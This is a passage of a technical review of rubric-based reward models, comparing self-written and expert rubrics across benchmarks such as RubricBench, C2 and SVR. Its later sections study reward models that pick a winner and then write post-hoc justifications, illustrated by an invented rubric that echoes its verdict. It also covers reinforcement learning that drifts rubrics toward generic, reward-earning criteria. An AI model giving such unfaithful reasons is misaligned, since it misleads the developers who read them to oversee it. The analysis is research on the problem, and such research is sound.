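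Free-form reasoning therefore helps most on prompts that pose a problem to solve, and it can hurt on others. Rubrics are supposed to help with those other prompts, but RM-R1 also scores lower than DirectJudge on Chat Hard (83.1 vs. 85.1), although the two were trained on different data.

### The best RM-R1 average came without a rubric prompt

Only the RM-R1 models built on instruction-following versions of Qwen receive the full Chain-of-Rubrics prompt. The DeepSeek-distilled models receive a short prompt that the paper also calls Chain-of-Rubrics, but it includes nothing about criteria, weights or solutions.

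| Parameters | Qwen family, rubric prompt | DeepSeek family, verdict-only prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 | 69.2 |
| 14 billion | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| 32 billion | 81.2 | 81.5 |

These averages cover the same three benchmarks, and the model with the highest average was not told to write a rubric. Top accuracy in this group therefore doesn't require an explicit instruction to write one.

This doesn't mean rubrics are useless. The DeepSeek family started from models that could already reason at length, and its strengths reflect that. At 32 billion parameters, the DeepSeek model beats the Qwen model on RM-Bench's maths questions by 91.8 to 80.2 and on code by 74.1 to 66.8, but the Qwen model leads on RMB by 73.0 to 69.8. This pattern could mean that rubrics help on open-ended prompts, but it would fit equally well if the DeepSeek reasoner specialises in maths. The 7-billion-parameter result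 probably has a similar cause, since DeepSeek started its reasoner of that size from a maths model.

A direct test would give both prompts to both families. Chen and colleagues don't report one, so their main evidence that rubrics matter is the 0.6-point difference in the ablation.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

To test the effect of length, Chen and colleagues trained and ran a 14-billion-parameter model with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Its average over the three benchmarks rose with the limit, by about four points in total. The model came from the DeepSeek family, so the benefit came from longer reasoning under the verdict-only prompt. Because the limit changed in both training and use, the result doesn't show what an already trained model would gain from more tokens.

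*Reward Reasoning Model* tests that more directly. It cuts off trained models' reasoning at different limits and allows only a little text afterwards, so that they can't continue reasoning in it. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with longer limits for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

A rubric adds text, so any gain from it could come from the extra length instead of the rubric's content. But adding length for its own sake doesn't seem to help. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) added a small training bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens and a penalty for reaching the maximum length. Their 7-billion-parameter judge's F1 score fell from 75.1 to 71.3 on a test with human labels.

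Chen and colleagues tested the RM-R1 recipe on Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that larger models improved more. Their plot also shows points at 3 and 72 billion, but they extrapolated these from a straight line through the three measured points. They say the results "strongly support a scaling law", but three points are weak evidence for that claim. The test also compares the whole recipe with no training, so it can't show whether larger models make better use of rubrics.

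### Reward models that need no rubric

RRM-32B shows that a reward model can score as well as RM-R1 without writing its own criteria. It started from the same DeepSeek-distilled reasoner as the largest RM-R1 of that family. On the eleven tests in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, it averages 65.8, while the two RM-R1 models of that size average 65.6 with the verdict-only prompt and 63.8 with the rubric prompt. Those two models' Chat Hard scores appear to be swapped in the table, and correcting this gives averages of 65.3 and 64.0. RRM also had about 420,000 training pairs, several times as many as RM-R1, so these scores don't show which method is better.

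JudgeLRM reasons before scoring both answers from 1 to 10, using four fixed criteria. It averages 47.2 on the same tests, compared with 57.3 for the rubric-prompted RM-R1 of the same size. That gap is not strong evidence for rubrics, because RRM-7B, which doesn't write them either, reaches 53.2. JudgeLRM was trained on a different dataset with labels from GPT-4, which may well account for much of its deficit.

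Whitehouse and colleagues ran the best-controlled prompt comparison. Their smaller judge averaged 61.5 over six tests with the plain thinking prompt and 61.7 with the planning prompt. It wrote criteria and reference answers even with the plain prompt, so removing the instruction doesn't necessarily remove the rubric. A small difference between prompts may mean only that a trained model no longer needs the instruction.

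### Removing or swapping the rubric

Kawabata and Sugawara avoid this problem by keeping the reward model fixed and changing the rubric it receives. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to reason about preference pairs without rubrics, then supplied rubrics at test time. These are averages over four benchmarks:

| Rubric | Tulu 3 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Written by the same base model | 52.8 | 75.6 |
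| Written by Qwen 3 32B | 70.4 | 78.4 |

Self-written rubrics hurt one model and slightly helped the other. The test is a little unfair to these rubrics, because neither the rubric writer nor the reward model had been trained with rubrics. The 15-point gain for Tulu 3 is also hard to interpret, because the larger model saw both answers before writing its rubric. The rubric could therefore reflect that model's judgment of which answer was better.

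Training the rubric writer helped. Kawabata and Sugawara sampled 16 rubrics per pair and trained the writer to prefer those that moved a judge towards the right answer. With these rubrics, the same fixed reward models scored 1.3 and 1.6 points higher than without a rubric, averaged over three benchmarks. This is probably the cleanest estimate of what a trained rubric adds, though it doesn't account for the extra computation.

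Their full system, C2, also trains the reward model to reject misleading rubrics. It uses about 2.5 times as many tokens per judgment as the rubric-free model, so the researchers gave that model 2.5 times as many votes. C2 still scored higher on RewardBench, by two to three points with Tulu 3 and about two with Qwen 3. More computation at test time can't explain that lead, but more training might, since C2's reward model was trained on over 14,000 examples and the rubric-free model on 5,000, though both sets came from the same pool of preference pairs.

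Rubrics appear to matter more for judging agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), the judge receives one rubric for the type of task and another for the specific instruction. Removing either lowered F1 by 2.0 points, and removing both lowered it by 5.9. These figures suggest that the two rubrics overlap, since either one alone recovers most of the loss, although the paper calls them complementary. The ablation doesn't control for the amount of computation, but in a separate comparison using a smaller model, the rubric system scored 84.2 with about 19,000 tokens per task, while a rival that didn't use these rubrics scored 83.0 with 71,000.

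The difference looks even larger in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where existing reward models and judges score 40–47% and systems that write rubrics score about 58%. But in the study's no-rubric condition, the judge gives a verdict without written reasoning, so a gain over that condition could come from the reasoning alone.

An average over all rubrics can also hide large effects in both directions. Kawabata and Sugawara took 300 difficult pairs for which the base model had written both a good and a bad rubric, as graded by GPT-5. Qwen 3 judged 61.0% of these pairs correctly without a rubric, 62.4% with a random one, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. The rubric's content clearly affects the reward model's accuracy. The size of the effect is less certain, because GPT-5 graded rubrics partly on how well they separated the chosen answer from the rejected one,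 so a rubric could get a high grade just by favouring the right answer.

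## How good are self-written rubrics compared with those people write?

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help a model to judge, and whether it matters which principles it gets. They had GPT-4o write principles and then score the answers, four times for each example, and kept the principles that had led to the right scores. Two models then judged test pairs with no principles, with their own, and with the filtered ones. These are their accuracies in per cent on Chat Hard and on PPE's instruction-following test:

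| Principles | GPT-4o, Chat Hard | GPT-4o, instructions | Gemma 2 27B, Chat Hard | Gemma 2 27B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o scored almost the same with its own principles as without any, and less than two points higher with the filtered principles. Gemma, the weaker judge, gained nearly five points on Chat Hard from its own principles and another four from the filtered principles, which GPT-4o had written.

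The filter relied on the correct labels, so it can't be used on new pairs that lack them. It also keeps poor principles that happened to come before a correct score. The filtered results give a rough idea of how much a judge could gain from better principles.

### Expert rubrics on RubricBench

*RubricBench*, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, compares self-written rubrics with those written by human experts. It has 1,147 preference pairs from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. About 37% of the pairs are general chat, 24% coding, 24% science and maths, 9% instruction following and 7% safety.

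The researchers kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways. Some prompts combine several requirements, including unstated ones, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents. In some pairs, the rejected answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. In others, judge models' written evaluations contained at least two distinct reasoning errors.

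Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions and dropped anything subjective or inessential. Each rubric has two to ten yes-or-no questions, usually four to six.

Judge models then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the expert rubric:

| Judge | Expert | Self-written | No rubric | Expert minus self-written |
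|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 40.2 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 38.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 52.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 56.4 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 24.9 |

The last column averages 26.4 points and hardly depends on how strong the judge is. With self-written rubrics, DeepSeek gained 19 points over judging without a rubric, but the other judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5. Even those gains are hard to interpret, because the paper describes the no-rubric condition as a verdict without explicit reasoning, but the prompt it prints includes an instruction to reason before choosing.

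Two people also judged a random 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time with the expert rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's. Gemini itself scored 83% and 54%. This is good evidence that Gemini's rubrics are the problem, since people did badly with them too. But the two people never judged without a rubric, so it's unclear whether Gemini's rubrics misled them or just kept them from using their own judgment.

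### What the models leave out

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics themselves. They measured rubric recall, the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric includes, and the hallucination rate, the share of generated criteria that match no expert criterion. A language model judged the matches, counting two criteria as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. It agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200.

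| Rubric-writing method | Average number of criteria | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

CheckEval, which starts from general criteria that people selected, has the best recall but still misses nearly half of what the experts listed.

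"Hallucination" is a misleading name for the other measure, because a sensible criterion counts as a hallucination if the experts left it out. Long rubrics also score badly almost regardless of their quality. If an expert rubric has six criteria and a generated one has fifteen, at least nine of the fifteen will usually go unmatched, so the hallucination rate will usually be at least 60% even if the generated rubric covers all six expert criteria.

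The two kinds of rubric look more alike in another of the paper's comparisons, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5 (essential). Human criteria averaged 3.83 and generated ones 3.68. Claude gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the generated criteria, but also to 10.1% of the human ones. Models seem to miss the one or two criteria that matter for a difficult pair more often than they write nonsense.

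One published failure shows how this happens. A user asks for generic Java code that turns SQL queries into MongoDB queries and can "handle all the cases". SQL and MongoDB are two ways of querying databases, and no short program can translate every query from one to the other. Answer A is a partial converter presented as handling everything. Answer B explains that full coverage isn't feasible and proposes code for a limited set of queries.

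The expert rubric requires an answer to acknowledge that "all cases" is unrealistic, define which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The generated rubric treats "all cases" as a binding requirement and also requires a particular software library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. B wins under the expert rubric, but A wins under the generated one because it looks like a complete implementation and B loses marks for acknowledging its limits.

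The generated rubric mistakenly restates the request as a checklist, when a good answer has to question the request. Checking answers carefully against the rubric can't correct that mistake. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same prompt to illustrate a judge misapplying an expert rubric. There, the judge wrongly chooses answer B, whose conversion logic consists only of comments. If both examples use the same two answers, the paper treats B as right in one place and wrong in another.

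Even with expert rubrics, the judges get at least 15% of pairs wrong, sometimes after noting that an answer fails an essential criterion.

### More computation doesn't help much

Accuracy didn't improve when Zhang and colleagues sampled more rubrics for each prompt to see if the model would find criteria it had missed. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at around 57%. Having the model revise its rubric made little difference. Gemini's accuracy went from 58.0% to 58.6%, then back to 58.2%.

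Adding human criteria did help. Gemini scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen expert criteria and 85.3% with eight. The paper presents this as a contrast in how the two kinds of rubric scale with computation, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because each added expert criterion brings in new information from a person, while another sample from the same model mostly repeats what the model has already written. Still, the result rules out the idea that a model will write the missing criteria if it is sampled enough times, at least for these two models and these prompts.

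### How much of the gap comes from the benchmark?

A gap of about 27 points is probably much larger than most users of reward models would see, because the researchers selected pairs that mislead models. Without a rubric, two of the judges in the table score below chance. Selecting such pairs hurts self-written rubrics, which come from the models' own judgment, in a way that it doesn't hurt expert rubrics.

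*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared self-written rubrics with criteria learned from preference data. On RubricBench, the learned criteria did about as well as expert rubrics and beat self-written ones by 23.8 points. The lead was smaller, at 8.7 points, on pairs from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, where GPT-OSS-120B averaged 78.5% with its own rubrics, 87.2% with the learned criteria and 87.0% with no rubric.

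The same study shows that the smaller differences are sensitive to prompts and settings. Self-written rubrics raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on RubricBench from 40.2% to 46.7% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but lowered it from 56.1% to 51.8% in Sun and colleagues' experiment on the same pairs. It is therefore uncertain whether this model judges better with its own rubrics than with none. In both studies, though, it judged less accurately with its own rubrics than with better criteria.

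Expert rubrics also reflect the experts' own conventions, which can be debatable. The user who asked about saving 120,000 for 30 years gave no interest rate. Under the full expert rubric, which *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* reprints, an answer should avoid concrete calculations when such details are missing. The rubric would therefore penalise a correct calculation at a clearly stated 3%, which many users would find more helpful than a list of questions. Rejecting the answer was still defensible because its arithmetic was also wrong, but the expert rubric doesn't check arithmetic.

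The expert rubric for the college recommendation has a stranger criterion, that the answer be a continuous paragraph without bullet points. The user didn't ask for that, so people invent requirements too. The preferred answer has no bullet points and the rejected one does, but one case can't show whether the annotators knew anything about the answers. The extra criterion may not have changed the verdict either, because the count of the letter p already separates the two.

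Conventions matter most for safety. Self-written rubrics led to the right choice in only about 25% to 50% of the 80 safety pairs, compared with about 90% for expert rubrics. In one example, a user asks for a detailed description of a real celebrity's headless body. The generated rubric rewards sensory detail, while the expert rubric requires a refusal. A model can't infer a particular developer's safety policy from the prompt alone, so developers could close some of this gap by giving the policy to the model that writes the rubric.

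It would help to know how much two experts' rubrics overlap. Zhang and colleagues had two independent expert rubrics for every prompt, but they report agreement only for the matching step. If two experts recovered only 60% of each other's criteria, CheckEval's 53.8% would look rather good.

### Support Vector Rubrics: learning criteria from labelled pairs

Sun and colleagues think self-written rubrics fail because models describe good answers in general, when a judge needs criteria that separate two similar ones. Their system, SVR, doesn't write a new rubric for each prompt. It builds a bank of about 1,000 criteria and learns which to use, in these steps:

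1. A language model reads a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, knowing which is which, and proposes two to six criteria that the preferred answer meets better. The system merges near-duplicates.
2. A judge compares the two answers on each criterion. The result, *z*, is the difference between the two pass-or-fail verdicts, plus or minus 0.25 for whichever answer is better on that criterion.
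3. A small neural network, the selector, reads the words of the prompt and gives each criterion a share α, usually zero. Each criterion also has a weight *w* that is the same for all prompts.
4. Training adjusts the shares and weights so that the preferred answer wins.
5. The system finds pairs that it still gets wrong or only just gets right. A language model writes a new answer for each that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one, and the system derives further criteria from these.

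The verdict depends on the sign of

$$F=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i$$

Suppose two criteria apply. The first has α = 0.6 and *w* = 2, and only answer A passes it, so *z* = 1.25. The second has α = 0.4 and *w* = 1. Both answers pass it, but B does slightly better, so *z* = −0.25. Then *F* = 0.6 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.4, and A wins. The name comes from support vector machines, which also place their boundary using the cases closest to it.

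In use, the selector sees only the prompt and picks six criteria. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the results on RubricBench were:

| Criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2 |
| Self-written | 59.0 |
| SVR | 82.8 |
| SVR, equal weights for the six selected | 64.3 |
| Expert | 83.1 |

The bank also works with judges that weren't used to train it. It averaged 80.6% across five judges, compared with 57.3% for self-written rubrics.

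SVR almost matches the expert rubrics, but unlike a self-written rubric, it had the help of 36,591 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. The researchers removed examples that shared long runs of words with the test sets, so the system probably hasn't memorised the test pairs, but it may well have learned the preferences of the people who labelled them. The paper's subtitle describes closing the gap between "self-generated and human rubrics", but SVR nearly closes it by using human preferences in place of human rubrics.

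SVR also seems to reach its verdicts very differently from the experts. Without the learned weights, its accuracy falls by 18.5 points, to only 5.3 above self-written rubrics, so most of the gain comes from weighting the criteria well and much less from wording them better. With a single criterion per prompt, SVR still scores 81.5%, which Sun and colleagues explain by saying that hard pairs often depend on one decisive point. But nearly half of RubricBench is code, science and maths, and the selector chose the criteria for those subjects only 34 times in about 45,700 selections. SVR therefore seems to judge those pairs using a few general criteria. However, that total is about 40 selections per pair, although the system keeps only six, so the counts may not mean exactly what the paper says.

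One possible explanation is that they pick up the benchmark's selection rule. Many of its rejected answers are much longer than the preferred ones, so a heavily weighted criterion that penalizes unrequested material would work well on any subject. Testing a judge that always picks the shorter answer would show how much this contributes.

SVR and the expert rubrics also make different mistakes. Of all pairs, about 13% are judged correctly only by SVR, about 13% only by the expert rubrics, and 3.7% by neither. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2.9%. When one user wanted a self-introduction polished, SVR chose a neat list of suggestions, because its bank has criteria for structure and coherence but none for whether the answer did what the user wanted. The expert rubric required a revised text and chose correctly. When another user wanted a polite email reply, the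 expert rubric's emphasis on completeness favoured a long draft with topics nobody had asked for. SVR chose the short reply, which matched the label.

### C2: letting the judge reject a rubric

In C2 ("cooperative yet critical", April 2026), Kawabata and Sugawara accept that some self-written rubrics will be bad and train the judge to ignore them. They first measured how a random self-written rubric changes a judge's confidence in the right answer, and found that most rubrics barely change it. For the weaker of their two models, the rubrics that did have an effect lowered that confidence more often than they raised it.

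C2 needs examples of helpful and misleading rubrics, which it gets from ordinary preference pairs. Let *p* be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer. The margin is

$$m=\log p-\log(1-p)$$

which is positive when the judge leans the right way. Suppose *p* is 0.40 without a rubric, so *m* = −0.41. A rubric that raises *p* to 0.45 doesn't count as helpful, because the judge is still wrong. One that raises it to 0.70 does, with *m* = 0.85. A rubric that lowers *p* to 0.30 counts as misleading. From 16 samples per pair, the researchers keep the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one.

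The rubric writer learns to prefer the first to the second. The judge learns to label a rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before it gives its verdict, with a reward for each correct decision. In use, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards it and has the judge decide again without one.

Kawabata and Sugawara tested this on the 300 pairs for which they had both a good and a bad rubric, raising the share of bad rubrics from 10% to 90%. With Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of an ordinary reasoning reward model fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. With Tulu 3, a weaker model, the ordinary version fell from 53% to 39% and C2 from 51% to 46%. C2's slightly lower accuracy with Tulu 3 when only 10% of the rubrics were bad suggests that a weak judge sometimes rejects rubrics that would have helped it.

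Over four standard benchmarks, C2 raised the Qwen model's average from 74.7 to 78.5, matching the ordinary reward model when it used rubrics from a model four times as large. But Tulu 3 reached only 58.3 with C2, compared with 70.4 with the larger model's rubrics. In the ablation, removing examples of misleading rubrics hurt most, lowering the three-benchmark average by 3.6 points for Tulu 3 and 2.8 for Qwen.

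C2 makes a reward model more robust without making its rubrics much more like an expert's. In C2, a rubric is "helpful" if it moves the judge towards the label, which is the only test, and the rubric's writer can see both answers. A rubric that implicitly favours the better answer would therefore pass as easily as one that lists what the user needs.

### Borrowing from experts, and comparing strong answers with weak ones

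*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) generates new rubrics using expert-written ones as examples. For each new question, the system finds similar questions in a collection and adds their rubrics to the prompt, 20 of them for health questions. For a question about chest pain, the prompt might include rubrics in which physicians gave marks for urgent referral in similar cases. Rubrics generated without examples matched human ones poorly. Adding the retrieved examples brought them closer and made them better at telling good answers from bad ones.

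The second finding comes from an easy test, in which physicians wrote the good answers and a model told to follow rubrics for unrelated questions wrote the bad ones. Retrieval also requires expert rubrics in the right field, which most developers lack. But it is a simple way to pass on conventions that a model couldn't infer, such as how cautious medical advice should be.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, October 2026) uses no preference labels or expert rubrics. It collects answers to each prompt from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B, and assumes that the strong model's answers are usually better. For each criterion, it subtracts the weak model's pass rate from the strong model's. If 80% of the strong answers and 30% of the weak ones pass, the difference is +0.5. A negative value suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing.

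The system drafts five rubrics and keeps the one with the largest average difference. It then looks for gaps, partly by writing an answer that meets every criterion and having a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric find faults in it. Each fault can become a new criterion. Next, it removes criteria with a difference below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could meet. It runs the adding and removing steps twice.

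Tkachenko and colleagues tested generated rubrics by ranking eight models' answers to each task twice, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Rubricon averaged 0.428 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method. Its first drafts averaged 0.359, so refinement helped, but its rankings still differ a great deal from the experts'. On RubricBench, Rubricon was right on 59.8% of the pairs that it scored clearly differently, only half a percentage point ahead of the next method and well within the margin of error. This is far below the 83–85% that most judges reach with expert rubrics, although different judging procedures make an exact comparison hard.

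The assumption behind the pass rates has a weakness because strong models also write longer and more polished answers, so a criterion that rewards polish will show a clear positive difference.

Tkachenko and colleagues found problems in the expert rubrics too. They left out one benchmark's chemistry questions because of vague criteria and inconsistent requirements for numerical precision. On HealthBench, physician-written answers didn't score highly under the physicians' own rubrics. The researchers recommend that experts review and correct generated rubrics, which takes far less time than writing them from scratch. Given the results so far, this seems sensible wherever the criteria themselves matter.

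### Training for accuracy can make rubrics less like an expert's

ReVeR, whose rubric writer is given only the prompt, shows most clearly how training changes a rubric. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* compares ReVeR's rubrics with expert ones on RubricBench's chat and instruction-following prompts. F1 here combines recall with precision, which is the share of generated criteria that match an expert criterion.

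| System | Chat: F1 | Chat: accuracy | Instructions: F1 | Instructions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | 23.6 | 49.6 | 34.9 | 50.4 |
| ReVeR after distillation | 32.1 | 52.7 | 46.3 | 61.0 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 52.3 | 38.1 | 62.1 |

After distillation, ReVeR's rubrics matched the experts' more closely than did those of Rubric-ARM, which learned from rubrics written by comparing answers. Reinforcement learning then removed most of this advantage, cutting ReVeR's F1 lead from 8.5 points to 3.4 on chat and from 11.4 to 3.2 on instructions, while accuracy barely changed.

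The reward explains much of this, since a rubric that leaves the two answers tied earns nothing. A rubric with only hard rules would tie on the roughly 41% of pairs where both answers meet the same number of rules. Adding a principle almost always breaks the tie, and it favours the better answer about 58% of the time, which adds roughly 0.41 × 0.58 ≈ 0.24 reward per pair. Even a principle that the judge scored at random would add about 0.2.

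Generic principles are the easiest to add, because one such as "accurate and well organised" suits any prompt and takes no analysis of the task. Leaving out a specific rule often doesn't change the rubric writer's reward. If a user wants a reply in Spanish and both answers are in Spanish, a rule requiring Spanish gives each a point and doesn't affect which one wins. The omission matters only when a later answer is in English.

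The rubrics changed in this way, with the share of hard rules falling from 48% to 38% on chat and from 66% to 53% on instruction following. The expert criteria that disappeared included writing entirely in Spanish, using only capital letters and following the rhyme scheme of a limerick. On chat, the share of criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%. Ties fell from 3.5% to 0.9% of chat pairs and from 4.1% to 1.4% of instruction pairs. Ties were already rare after distillation, when most rubrics contained a principle, so breaking them can't account for the whole shift. Rubrics also weren't penalized for dropping shared requirements, which probably explains some of the rest.

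Accuracy held steady because fewer pairs ended in a tie, which counts as an error, but principles decided more pairs, often incorrectly, which offset the gain. After reinforcement learning, ReVeR was right on 77.1% of the instruction pairs that hard rules decided and 46.5% of those that principles decided.

A strict matcher may exaggerate the loss. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step structure. The matcher accepted the distilled rubric's requirement that the answer be "presented in an organized, coherent manner" as a match, but rejected the later rubric's requirement that it be "sufficiently clear and organized to be followed". Neither rubric included the experts' most useful insight, that the user probably wanted advice on healthy drinking habits rather than instructions on how to swallow.

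Covering more of the experts' criteria is linked to higher accuracy on instruction following but not on chat. On instruction following, the final version of ReVeR was right on 37% of pairs when its rubric covered none of the expert criteria, 64% when it covered two and 72% when it covered three. On chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many criteria the rubric covered.

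## Does the written rubric decide the verdict or justify it afterwards?

Verdict-only training can't tell the two apart, because it pays the same reward for both. Suppose a user asks for a friendly 50-word description of a coastal walk. Answer B is livelier than Answer A but runs to 80 words, and the preference label favours B. A reward model might fill in the same rubric in two ways:

| Criterion | Careful evaluation | Echo of the verdict |
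|---|---|---|
| Keeps to 50 words | A | B |
| Friendly tone | tie | B |
| Names places on the route | B | B |
| Gives a vivid sense of the walk | B | B |
| **Verdict** | **B** | **B** |

In the last column, the model chose B first and then marked every criterion in B's favor, including the word limit, which B breaks. RM-R1's training would give both evaluations a reward of 1.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, put the point formally. If a correct verdict *v\** earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

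$$\sum_{z,e}p(z,e,v^*\mid x,y_a,y_b)=p(v^*\mid x,y_a,y_b)$$

The sum runs over every rubric *z* and evaluation *e*, so it depends only on the total probability of the right verdict. Shifting all of that probability from careful evaluations to echoes leaves the sum unchanged.

A reward model choosing between two answers can easily reach the right verdict without sound reasoning, since a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning on maths problems from MATH-500, but often picked the right answer while writing a flawed critique on preference pairs from HelpSteer3.

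Whether the rubric decides the verdict matters to anyone who reads rubrics to oversee a reward model. If the model favours length but its rubrics mention only accuracy and tone, a developer who checks a hundred of them will find nothing to fix, while the policy learns to write longer answers. Deleting a bad criterion may also leave the verdict unchanged. A scalar reward model is just as opaque, but it produces no explanation that could falsely reassure the developer.

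A trustworthy evaluation needs a sensible rubric, correct marks on each criterion, and a final verdict that follows from those marks. The echo in the table has sensible criteria and a verdict that follows from its marks, but the marks are wrong. Even an evaluation that meets all three requirements could be a post-hoc rationalisation, because a model that picks B at once may still find valid reasons for B. To rule that out, researchers have to change the rubric and see whether the verdict changes too.

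### What verdict-only training does to the reasons

STEP-GRM, a rubric-writing reward model from November 2026, provides the most detailed measurements. The model first learned to imitate a larger model's evaluations, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict. During the second stage, its preference accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but agreement between its criteria and those in human feedback fell from 30.18 to 27.43, and the accuracy of its criterion-level verdicts fell from 58.62 to 54.28.

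Two earlier studies had found much the same with other measures. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures "rationale consistency", the share of human annotators' points that a model recovers in its own reasons. GPT-5 first splits the explanations that HelpSteer3's annotators wrote for each pair into three to seven points. The model under test then lists its five most important reasons, and another language model matches these one to one with the human points.

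In one pair, the user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred Answer B because Answer A never mentions Tips, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, though they noted that B omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but for its emojis, clear labels and a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters". It matched none of the experts' four points. The larger o3 checked the lengths and the product name, and matched three.

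Across the benchmark, the two models chose about equally well, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested reached only about 0.4 on this measure. Wang and colleagues call the pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to serve a hidden goal. Their results show models giving poor reasons for right answers, which they can do without a hidden goal.

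Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a verdict-only reward. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108 on HelpSteer3, and from 0.2385 to 0.1677 on creative-writing data labelled by a different group of annotators. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. They suggest that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it. The results fit that explanation, but the model may also have learned that comparisons take effort and aren't rewarded.

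Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measure "spurious correctness", the share of correct verdicts whose reasons miss the decisive difference between the answers. In their illustration, a user's presentation went terribly, and a reward model prefers the kinder reply because it has bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro compares each written evaluation with a reference explanation and rejects it if it is vague or names the wrong difference. These are the results on HelpSteer3, in per cent:

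| Model | Correct verdicts | Spurious share of these | Verdict and reasons both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| + verdict-only reward | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| + R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 |
| + verdict-only reward | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| + R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 |

On this dataset, the larger model shows the same decline as STEP-GRM, but the smaller one doesn't. The smaller model's spurious share did rise by one to two points on RewardBench 2 and PPE. Training only on verdicts therefore seems to worsen a model's reasons often, but not always.

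### How far to trust these measures

All three teams use HelpSteer3 and score the reasons with language models, so their results are less independent than they look.

The matching seems fairly robust. The scores hardly changed when Wang and colleagues replaced the model that does the matching. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's decisions with human ones on 53 evaluations and found an F1 of 0.90, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

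Their reference explanations are a bigger worry. RewardBench 2 and PPE come with labels but no explanations, so Gemini wrote the explanations after being given the correct label. It was told to support that label and, if the answers didn't differ in any important way, to justify it by minor factors such as tone. So on those two datasets, the explanations used to detect post-hoc rationalisation are themselves post-hoc rationalisations. The HelpSteer3 figures are more reliable because Gemini made those explanations by merging comments that people had written. Gemini also has the lowest spurious share of any model in the study, 5.6% on HelpSteer3, but it was graded against reference explanations it had produced itself.

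For STEP-GRM, Qwen3.5-Plus both turned the human feedback into reference evaluations and did the scoring. It checked STEP-GRM's verdict on a criterion only when that criterion matched a human one. Each version of STEP-GRM writes different criteria, so the scores of 58.62 and 54.28 are based on different sets of criteria, and some of the fall could come from a change in which criteria matched.

A valid reason can also differ from the human one. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little in practice, because the strongest models converge on the reference explanations. However, those models may converge because they share tendencies with Gemini.

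### Rewarding the reasons as well

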